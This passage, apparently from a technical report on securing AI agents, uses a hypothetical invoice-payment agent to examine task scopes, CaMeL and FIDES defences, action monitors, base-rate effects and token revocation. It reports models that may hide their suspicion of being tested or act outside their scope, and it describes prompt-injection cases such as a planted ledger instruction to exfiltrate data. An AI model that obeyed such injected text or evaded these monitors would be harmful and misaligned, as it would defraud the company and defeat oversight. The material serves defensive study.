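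Discarding runs in which the model suspects a test also works only if it writes that suspicion down. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, so it may suspect a test without writing so. If the model recognised every test and behaved well for that reason, no number of clean runs would bound how often it misbehaves in real use.

An agent's belief that it is in a test can raise the measured rate as well as lower it. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced the supply chain attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts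 of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their scope. An agent that makes the same mistake with live payments could be as careless as it would be in a test.

Testers can make the model less likely to recognise a test by using real email, realistic account histories and working tools, and by removing names such as "test supplier". They should publish the share of runs in which the model mentions a test, and the measured rate with and without those runs. A large difference between the two rates is a reason to distrust both.

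### Choosing a correction

A worst-case rate by attacker budget suits a system where somebody can limit the number of attempts and tolerate an occasional successful attack. OpenAI reports jailbreak resistance this way: if the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. A company should give the rate for its most serious violation and count attempts across all senders, because a fraudster can open new email accounts. Suppose each campaign of 15 emails has a 2% chance of success and the company faces one a week. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 65%. That might be acceptable for an agent that sorts email into folders, because a clerk can move a message back.

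Fresh scenarios are the better remedy when the work has changed and the company can still sample from it. A new supplier, language or tool requires new cases that engineers haven't used to adjust the agent. For attacks, the company needs new testers or at least new methods, as in CAISI's exercise. It can use the result to check whether a change made the agent easier to hijack, but the result holds only for attackers about as skilled and persistent as the testers and doesn't guarantee a limit on what a better attacker will achieve.

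When attempts take little effort, nobody can cap them, and one success would do too much harm, the company should treat an agent that has read untrusted text as compromised. This means assuming that the attacker chooses the agent's next action and relying on limits outside the model to make that action harmless. The company then doesn't need to estimate the attacker's success rate, but the limits also restrict the agent on most days, when nobody is attacking.

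The payment agent falls into this last group because every task starts with an email that an outsider wrote. Even an agent that reads only the company's own ledger can encounter outside text, such as an invoice description that a clerk copied in. Before the company exempts an agent, it has to trace who can write to each field the agent reads.

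## Limit what a single task can do

A company that treats its payment agent as compromised needs limits that hold whatever the agent tries. For example, the payment service, a conventional program outside the model, could send money only to bank accounts on an approved list. It could also total each task's payments and hold any payment that would take the total above $200 until a person approves it. If an attacker took control of the agent and requested $10,000 for a new account, the service would refuse, however many times the agent repeated the request.

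These limits form a task scope: the resources, actions, amounts and time that one task may use, enforced outside the model. A scope requires less knowledge of the agent because the chance of a given violation is a product:

P(violation) = P(the agent attempts it) × P(the attempt gets through)

Testing the agent estimates the first factor, which changes with the model, the email and the attacker. A scope can lower the second without anyone having to predict what the agent will attempt. If no attempt gets through, the product is zero whether the agent tries once in a million tasks or in every task. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, even a model with a hidden backdoor can't send a secret over a network path that doesn't exist. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the check and the system correctly classifies inputs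 as trusted or untrusted.

Gaps in conventional software also tend to be systematic. If one type of payment skips the check once, it will probably skip it every time, so assessors need to search for gaps more than count runs. They can also test the check without waiting for the model to misbehave. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserts the forbidden tool call directly into the agent's loop, as if an attacker had already taken over the model.

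### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The network company Cloudflare published a detailed design for task scopes in August 2026. In *The Agent Access Model*, Matt Silverlock proposes shrinking an agent's permissions so that each access decision leaves less to judge, whereas Google's Beyond Zero puts a reasoning model behind each decision. His example is an agent that compares a payment processor's settlement report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. The design works like this:

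1. A person writes a task template once for each kind of task. For the nightly job, it lists the processor's report, the two ledgers, a way to contact the processor's support desk, and one message to the finance channel. The system denies everything else.
2. When a task starts, an access engine finds the permissions that the template, the principal and the agent service have in common, then applies the data owner's rules. The result is the task's ceiling, which lasts ten minutes here. If the principal may read only one of the two ledgers, the task can read only that one.
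3. An identity broker issues a credential that expires no later than the task does. It works only with a secret key that the harness holds and the model never sees, so a stolen credential is useless on its own.
4. The harness checks every action against the ceiling. It freezes the complete request first, including the recipient, and then executes exactly what it checked. Otherwise an amount could change between the check and the payment. The network separately blocks connections to destinations outside the scope.
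5. When the agent asks for protected data, the system removes some of its permissions before handing the data over. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet because permissions can shrink during a task but never grow back.

In the nightly job, the settlement report counts as protected. The harness releases it only after every enforcement point confirms that it has cut off the processor and the support desk. If one fails to answer, the report stays blocked. After the release, the agent reads a ledger entry in which somebody has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness refuses because the permission has been removed. The summary can't carry the history out either, because its fixed format has room only for a status and some totals.

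Silverlock reports no tests of the design and calls it a reference architecture. Existing standards can already narrow a credential and bind it to a key, but no standard covers the ratchet or how the harness and network coordinate it. That coordination may be the hard part, because several components have to change state together and any failure stops the work. Silverlock gives no figures for the delay or for how much legitimate work the ratchet would block. Cloudflare sells network services on which companies could build such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the design.

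The model covers tasks that run under one person's or service's authority. If an agent serves a whole team, and Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't, an answer prepared for Alice can leak to Bob. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can build complete access control for that case today.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) gives similar advice in less detail. It announces a guide for companies that calls for permissions scoped to each task. The guide has three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) for organisations with different maturity and risk tolerance, and an eight-phase plan that runs from identity to memory safeguards. The announcement presents it as a practical framework and reports no tests.

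### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A scope limits which actions are possible, but hostile text can still influence which of those actions the agent takes. Two research systems, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, reduce that influence by keeping trusted instructions separate from untrusted data.

CaMeL builds on a two-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. For the payment agent, the privileged model would see only the company's own instruction, such as "pay the approved invoice that this email refers to". It would write a short program that reads the email, extracts the invoice number, looks the invoice up in the ledger and pays it if somebody has approved it. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, would read the email and return the number.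 An email that says "also pay this account" can't add a payment, because the program was complete before the quarantined model read the email.

The email can still supply false data, so a fraudster can choose the payment amount if the program takes it from the email. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy written in ordinary code checks those records before each tool call. The payment company's policy could require the amount and the account to come from the ledger. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded 23.1% of the time under CaMeL's normal policies and never in a stricter mode that also tracks how data influences which steps run.

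*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which the model still chooses each action after seeing the last result. Every piece of data carries two labels. The first marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. The second lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

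When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it, without seeing the contents. It can also open the variable, but then its later decisions count as untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Sometimes the agent needs only an answer from a fixed set. A yes or no to "does this email concern an invoice?" carries one bit of information, too little to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

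CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the planning model's program runs. The check maps every path the program could take and tests those paths against rules such as "no payment before an approval lookup". If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program. The check assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe programs. CaMeL still checks rules about actual values, such as amounts, during the task.

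### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. Attacks hijacked an ordinary agent 152 times. FIDES reduced that to 21 with its policies off and to zero with them on. But with them on, it completed 52.5% of the legitimate work in the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent without policies. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

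Newer models and a better planner recover much of the loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor built on FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the model which policies apply so that it can take them into account when planning. The paper also reports how often a person has to approve an action that the policy would otherwise block. These are its AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five repetitions.

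| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

No attacks succeed in this comparison, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject every harmful request. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run than FIDES. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost about 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES.

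The most recent figures for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who applied it to every agent in systems of cooperating agents. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even though they configured no data policies. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the results on these fixed attacks are little evidence of what CaMeL adds to the best models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

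CaMeL's completion rate varies widely between tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an evaluation by CaMeL's developers in which the system completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks. A company therefore has to measure the completion rate on its own tasks and with its own model.

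The protection doesn't carry over to every setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent (which checks tool calls against written rules) to command-line agents. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not clearly different from the rate with no defence. One likely reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so permission to use it allows too much. Progent also cut completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These results apply only to those adaptations.

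*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks, with software that repeatedly rewrites an injection using only feedback on whether each version worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Some defences still gave protection, especially those that limit what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise hostile text.

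### What the payment agent can still get wrong

The list of approved accounts and the $200 limit stop the worst thefts but not ordinary mistakes. The company can add a third rule requiring the payment service to match each payment to an approved, unpaid invoice.

| What could go wrong | Approved accounts and $200 limit | With invoice matching added |
|---|---|---|
| $150 goes to a fraudster's new account | Impossible | Impossible |
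| $5,000 goes out without a person's approval | Impossible | Impossible |
| A real supplier gets $180 for a $120 invoice | Possible | Impossible |
| The agent pays the same $150 invoice twice | Possible | Impossible |
| A real supplier gets $90 for an invoice nobody approved | Possible | Impossible |
| An employee approves a false invoice and the agent pays it | Possible | Possible |
| The agent fails to pay an invoice that is due | Possible | Possible |

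An action is impossible only if the service works and its records are right. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to replace a supplier's bank details, the fraudster's account will be on the approved list. The agent must therefore not have permission to edit the list, and clerks need a separate procedure for changes, such as calling the supplier on a known number to confirm them.

Simultaneous payments are another risk. If the agent requests two payments of $150 at once, the service may find that the task has spent nothing so far and release both. To prevent this, the service has to reserve each amount before it pays. It also has to recognise a retry, or a lost confirmation could lead to a second payment.

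Invoice matching can't make the agent pay what is due, so the company still has to test how often the agent leaves invoices unpaid. Many other jobs have no record, like an approved invoice, that states the right action in advance.

### Open-ended tasks

Nobody can list in advance every action needed for a task like "find out why our cloud bill doubled and fix it". The agent will fail if its scope is too narrow, but a scope wide enough for anything it might need hardly limits it.

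A company needs only one template for each kind of task, so a single template could cover all 1,000 of the payment agent's daily tasks. Silverlock proposes using activity logs to find permissions that tasks never use and refusals that keep stopping legitimate work. A person then decides whether to change the template for future tasks. This decision needs care because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

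For less predictable work, a company can split the job in two. The first task gets wide permission to read billing records but can't change anything or send data outside. It ends with a proposal, such as shutting down three named servers. If a person approves, the second task gets permission only to shut down those three.

Some tasks are hard to scope even this way, and they are also the most open to attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content asked. "Deal with this email" is such a request, while "pay the approved invoice that this email refers to" fixes the action and leaves only the details open. If a company can't write a scope for a task, that is a reason to withhold consequential permissions.

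### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent may have legitimate reasons to read the salary table and to email a supplier. If it does both in the same task, it can leak every salary, even though each action is within its scope.

The ratchet deals with this by removing outside email once the agent has read the table. FIDES is more selective and refuses to send data to anyone not on its list of permitted readers. Both need someone to label the data correctly. The ratchet also blocks harmless messages, such as one telling the supplier that a payment will be late.

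Neither approach stops every leak. An agent can reveal information by which permitted actions it takes and the order it takes them in. For example, it could answer a supplier's email only if a certain salary is above $100,000. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret. Information sent to an approved recipient can also leak if that recipient has been compromised.

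Combining agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. Hostile text in the database couldn't change the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinator put a summary containing that text into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. When they sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

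### Actions that bypass the checks

A check on tool calls can't stop an action that isn't a tool call. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections and background processes that keep running after the call that started them ends. In its analysis, a gateway in front of remote tools checks only one of the 15 paths, and five paths bypass every control considered except those in the operating system's kernel.

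They then ran 15 actions covering four of the paths and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. With a gateway and the harness's own permission checks both running, the controls examined all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files and reading credentials, went ahead unchecked. A kernel-level control did the reverse and missed all seven tool calls, although in principle its position covers 13 of the 15 paths. It also records only low-level events such as "open this file", without showing which task they belong to. The results for the remaining 11 paths are based on analysis alone.

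The payment company can avoid much of this problem by putting the check in the payment service and giving only that service the credentials for the company's bank. Every payment then has to go through the check, whichever path the agent takes. This protects the bank account but not the supplier emails, which the agent could still copy elsewhere. To protect those, the company has to block outgoing network traffic by default and give the agent no command line.

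### Small losses across many tasks

With a limit of $200 per task, the agent can still pay out $200,000 a day without approval across its 1,000 daily tasks. If the company relies on the first two limits alone, a dishonest supplier could send 50 emails that each get the agent to pay $190, for a total of $9,500, without any task exceeding its scope. Cloudflare's ratchet doesn't prevent this, because it tracks what one task has done and each new task starts again from its template.

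The remedy is to keep a running total across tasks. If the payment service allows each supplier $600 a week without a person's approval, it would release three of the $190 payments and hold the fourth. All copies of the agent must share the same total, which should include all payments to a supplier, even under different email addresses. The company can set higher limits for suppliers it regularly pays more.

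Harm is harder to total across tasks when it isn't financial. An agent that reveals one customer's address in each of 1,000 tasks has leaked a customer list, and a daily limit on records read will catch this only if the limit is below the agent's normal use. But a leak that stays under the limit takes longer, which gives monitoring more time to detect it.

### Approvals that people stop reading

If 150 of the payment agent's daily tasks go over $200, a clerk who takes two minutes to check each one needs five hours a day. Almost all the requests will be fine, so the clerk may soon approve them without looking. Silverlock compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of fatigue but didn't measure it themselves.

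The better designs need fewer human approvals. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about 80% fewer than FIDES, partly because a person can vouch once for a whole email containing ten jobs instead of approving ten actions. But if they overlook a planted instruction in the email, they have approved whatever it leads to, which can do more harm than wrongly approving a single action.

The payment company could raise its limit to $1,000, which might reduce approval requests to 20 a day but would increase the possible loss per task fivefold. Invoice matching is a better option because it lets the company reserve approvals for unusual cases, such as the first payment to a supplier's new account. Each approval request should show the ledger entry and the account's history, but not the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

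A company can also plant false requests to test whether its clerks still read the requests they approve. If the clerks catch 60 out of 60, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 5%. If they miss many, the company should stop counting approval as a control.

### What a task scope must show

Before the company bases an access decision on a scope, it has to demonstrate complete mediation, meaning that every action the scope is supposed to limit passes through a check the agent can't alter. To test this, the company can list the paths by which money or data could leave, insert a forbidden action on each, and confirm the result in a record that the control didn't produce. Toyoda and colleagues also start each measurement by sending an action the policy must refuse, because a control can be running without yet enforcing anything. The company should repeat these tests whenever it adds a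 tool.

The scope also needs to state the maximum loss, both for one task and for all tasks over a day or a week. For the payment agent, the limits could be $200 per task and $600 per supplier per week without a person's approval. Multiplying the weekly limit by the number of approved suppliers gives the most the agent could misdirect in a week if every control worked and nobody noticed. If the loss can't be stated in dollars, perhaps because the harm is a leaked document, the scope should at least name the data that one task and one day of tasks can expose. The access policy can later use these figures to calculate the expected loss.

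Finally, the company should decide in advance how much legitimate work the scope may block, since employees may look for ways round a control that stops them too often. It can estimate the share of legitimate payments blocked without running the agent, by checking 1,000 randomly chosen past payments against the new rules. If the rules would have wrongly refused 12 of them, the rate is 1.2% and the upper bound about 1.9%. The company should count payments held for approval separately, because a hold delays the supplier's payment by hours, whereas a refusal leaves the invoice unpaid. It should also run the agent under the new limits, because after a refusal the agent may abandon a task it could have finished another way.

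## Monitor behaviour during the task and stop it in time

Invoice matching prevents most wrong payments, but it works only if the approval record is available when the agent asks to pay. Suppose the payment company keeps approvals in a separate system and can compare them with payments only overnight. During the day, its only checks are the list of approved accounts and the $200 limit, so the agent can still overpay a real supplier or pay an invoice twice. The company can monitor the agent for such violations and step in. Monitoring can serve three purposes.

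| Job | What the monitor observes | When it has to act | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | The requested action and the principal's instructions | Before the action takes effect | One refused action, which the agent may retry another way |
| Stop one run | All actions and refusals in the run so far | Before the next harmful action | One unfinished task |
| Notice a higher violation rate | Labelled results from many runs of one configuration | Within hours or days | All the agent's work until somebody investigates |

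A monitor that checks each action separately may allow a $150 payment that looks normal, while one that follows the whole run can detect that the agent has already paid that invoice. Neither will detect that wrong payments have risen from one a day to five since the last update, because each one still looks like an isolated mistake within its own run.

### Why normal behaviour is hard to define

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes two ways to detect misuse. Policy detection looks for behaviour ruled out in advance, while anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unusual for the subject. Anomaly detection needs a sound model of what is normal.

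That model is harder to build for an agent because an agent can do the same task in many ways. In the two runs on the Django bug, one agent looked in a single file and the other searched a whole directory. A baseline built from runs like the first would have flagged the second, the one that fixed the bug. The company could widen the baseline to include every harmless route, but then more harmful routes would fit it too. The company would also have to rebuild the baseline after each new release of the agent.

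Even a simple measure such as request rate can mislead. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a monitor that flags 60 or more requests a minute as suspicious. The monitor raised many false alarms during a test because the test program sent about 250 requests a second. A fast agent doing legitimate work would trigger the same rule.

A baseline is usually easier to set for results than for the steps that lead to them. The payment agent may read the ledger once or five times, but each email should lead to at most one payment. A second payment for the same email is therefore suspicious, whatever the agent did before it.

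### Most alarms are false when violations are rare

If the agent takes about ten actions per task and one task in a thousand contains a wrong payment, one action in 10,000 is a violation. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions. A million actions, or 100 days of work, would give these results:

- 100 actions are violations, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
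- 999,900 actions are harmless, and the monitor flags about 5,000 of them.

Only 80 of the 5,080 alarms are real, or 1.6%. A clerk would have to check about 51 alarms a day to find, on average, less than one violation. In general, if v is the share of actions that are violations, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

dv / (dv + f(1 − v))

Catching more violations would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor caught all 100 violations, that share would be 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% instead would raise it to 14%.

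Axelsson applied this reasoning to a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but the result holds whenever harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore such alarms. Burglars have long exploited this habit by getting round electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones.

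Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve as much analysis as true positives. This advice is practical for the payment company because one badly written rule may cause most of its false alarms.

A second check can also remove many false alarms. It adds little computation because it examines only 5,080 actions instead of a million. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind in its coding agent. A fast yes-or-no classifier wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check, which reasons before it answers, then reviews the flagged actions and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But it also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

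Anthropic's second check therefore keeps about 5% of false alarms and 89% of real ones. If the payment company's second check did equally well, 235 false alarms and 71 real ones would remain after 100 days, or about three alarms a day, nearly a quarter of them real. It would also dismiss nine real violations that the first check had flagged. The first check should be tuned to miss as little as possible, because the second is run only on what the first flags.

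False alarms also matter less if the monitor blocks only the flagged action and the agent finds another way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, recovers by itself after more than half of blocked actions. Stopping the whole run is more disruptive. With ten actions per task and a 0.5% false-alarm rate per action, the payment company would stop 4.9% of harmless runs, or about 49 tasks a day.

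### Measured error rates of action classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for classifiers that they use on their own coding agents. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's classifier independently. They used 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. The detailed results below come from a summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

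| Test | Violations | Missed | Harmless actions | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 10,000 real actions | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% | Real requests to act outside the sandbox that users had approved | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 142 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 111 actions on the same tasks | 19.8% |

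Anthropic's miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 52 actions, which gives a Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This is a false-alarm rate only if those requests were harmless, and the users' approval doesn't prove that they were, because people approve requests too readily.

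The independent test gave much worse results partly because its tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The test also showed that only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some actions, such as editing files inside the project, without sending them to it. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them. Another model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so some labels may be wrong.

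People can be worse than these classifiers at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in which one approval request had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier refused 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier.

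An agent may try again after an action is refused. Claude Code therefore stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present. If three independent attempts each had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time, though repeated attempts are rarely independent. The limit of 20 can interrupt harmless work. If 0.4% of harmless actions were refused, an agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 of them.

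### Rules that look for known sequences

Some monitors use fixed rules about the order of actions instead of a model. A rule might forbid any payment within five steps of reading an email that contains new bank details. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, tested eight such rules, derived from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o mini in AgentDojo. Zhang then ran the same attacks on agents built on eight models. The rules detected 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model, 69% on GPT-4o mini and only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

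Zhang's explanation is that successful attacks on some models nearly always follow the same few sequences, while on others they take many forms. If each rule catches exactly one pattern, n rules can't detect more than the combined share of the n most common patterns:

detection rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

With 100 equally common attack patterns, eight rules could catch at most 8% of attacks. When Zhang derived new rules from the attacks on Gemini, detection didn't improve.

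The bound depends on each rule catching only one pattern. The payment company's list of approved accounts stops every attack that ends in a payment to a new account, whatever steps come before it. Zhang extends the bound to allowlists, but a list of permitted actions can block any number of harmful sequences, including ones nobody has thought of.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Zhang estimated how common each pattern was using only attacks that the monitor had missed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper gives an upper limit of 27%, but its counts of attack patterns imply about 41%. All the tests used one benchmark, and two of the eight rules were switched off because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks. The results don't show that the formula reliably predicts detection, but they do give a company good reason to retest its rules whenever it changes the model.

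### Detecting a rise in the violation rate

The payment company's overnight comparison labels each of the day's runs as clean or a violation. The company can track the violation rate from these labels, but a test with a fixed number of runs may continue long after the answer is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

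Suppose the company considers a violation rate of 0.1% acceptable and 1% unacceptable. It allows a 1% chance of rejecting an agent with the acceptable rate (a false alarm) and a 5% chance of accepting one with the unacceptable rate (a miss). Each run changes a running score according to how much more likely its result would be at 1% than at 0.1%:

- A violation is ten times as likely, so it adds ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303.
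- A clean run is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.99/0.999), or −0.00905.

The company accepts the agent if the score falls to ln(0.05/0.99), or −2.986, and rejects it if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.554. The company can accept the agent after about 330 runs without a violation. Three violations add 6.908 to the score, so the company rejects the agent if they occur within about 260 runs. A single violation delays acceptance until about run 585.

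On average, the test takes about 430 runs if the true rate is 0.1% and 300 if it is 1%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 770. But accepting an agent after 330 clean runs is evidence only against a rate of 1% or more, and an agent with a rate of 0.4% would pass more often than not.

The test needs correctly labelled runs. If the company used the monitor's raw alarms as labels, 4.9% of harmless runs would count as violations and the test would soon reject a good agent. If the overnight comparison found only half of the violations, an agent with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 0.5%, and the test would accept it roughly 40% of the time instead of 5%. If people have to label the runs, they should label a random sample. At 50 runs a day, 330 runs take about a week.

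Repeating the test also increases the chance of rejecting a good agent. If the company restarts the test after each acceptance, it will complete about two tests a day. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, it could expect to reject a good agent about every six weeks.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Anytime-valid methods give a guarantee that covers every moment at once, so a company can look at the results after each run without increasing the chance of error. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such a method to decide which of a model's answers to release. Its example is a hospital that wants at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check, such as a check of a drug's dosage.

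The method treats each released answer as a bet that the failure rate is below a limit α. The company starts with an imaginary $1. Each answer that passes multiplies the money by 1 + λα, and each one that fails multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − α), where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is at or above α, the company can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every answer and, if the money reaches $20, conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below α.

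At the payment company's limit of 0.1%, the largest possible bet brings the money to $20 after about 3,000 clean runs, as many as the fixed test needs, but a single violation loses all the money. With a bet half that size, reaching $20 takes about 6,000 clean runs, but a violation only halves the money. The company then needs about 1,400 more clean runs to win back the loss.

Khosravi and Huo adjust the size of the bet to the results so far. Their formula gives very small bets when the limit is low, so at a limit of 0.1% it would take about three million clean runs to reach $20. They tested limits between 5% and 40%, where reaching $20 takes far fewer runs.

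Their system places separate bets on 15 confidence thresholds and releases answers up to the most permissive threshold whose bet has won. In 480 test streams, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. In their main comparison, it released about 53% of answers on average. They also reordered questions to create sudden changes in difficulty. The limit held in all 160 of these streams, but the system released nothing in nine of the 16 settings. This contradicts the paper's claim that the system kept releasing answers in every setting.

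The guarantee requires a program that labels every answer correctly. If the payment company could run such a program before each payment, it could block the wrong ones. Betting is more useful when the labels arrive later, as they do with the overnight comparison.

To detect a rise, the company can bet that the violation rate is above 0.1%. Wald's scores already amount to such a bet, since a violation multiplies the money by ten and a clean run loses about 0.9% of it. If the company starts with $1 and raises an alarm at $100, the chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is at most 1%. But 1,000 clean runs reduce the $1 to about a hundredth of a cent, and it would then take six violations in quick succession to raise an alarm. E. S. Page's 1954 method never lets the money fall below $1, so it detects late faults sooner, but a good agent will again set off a false alarm from time to time.

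### Withdrawing access before the harm is done

An alarm does not stop an agent that still has access. Agents usually hold an access token, a signed credential that a service accepts until it expires, often without checking with the issuer. Microsoft notes that users could previously keep access to Microsoft 365 services for up to an hour after their accounts were revoked.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages that let services react sooner. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the standard as final that September. There are messages for the end of a session, a change to a token's details, such as the holder's role, and a change in a subject's risk level to low, medium or high. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. If a monitor catches the payment agent making a wrong payment, the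 identity provider can tell the payment service to end the agent's session. The service can then refuse a token even though its signature and expiry time are still valid (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026).

The messages take time to arrive. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a goal of near real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), tokens in sessions that use continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours instead of 60 to 90 minutes, because Microsoft expects events to end access when necessary. If a message never reaches a service, the agent may therefore keep its access for much longer than with an ordinary token.

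Support for software identities is also limited. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft can cut off a high-risk, disabled or deleted identity from Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to cloud data, within minutes, but only if the identity is supported and requests the feature.

For the payment agent, which does 1,000 tasks a day with a limit of $200 each, the delay in stopping it determines how much money is at risk.

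| Time until access ends | Tasks in that time | Most the agent can pay without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | $2,000 |
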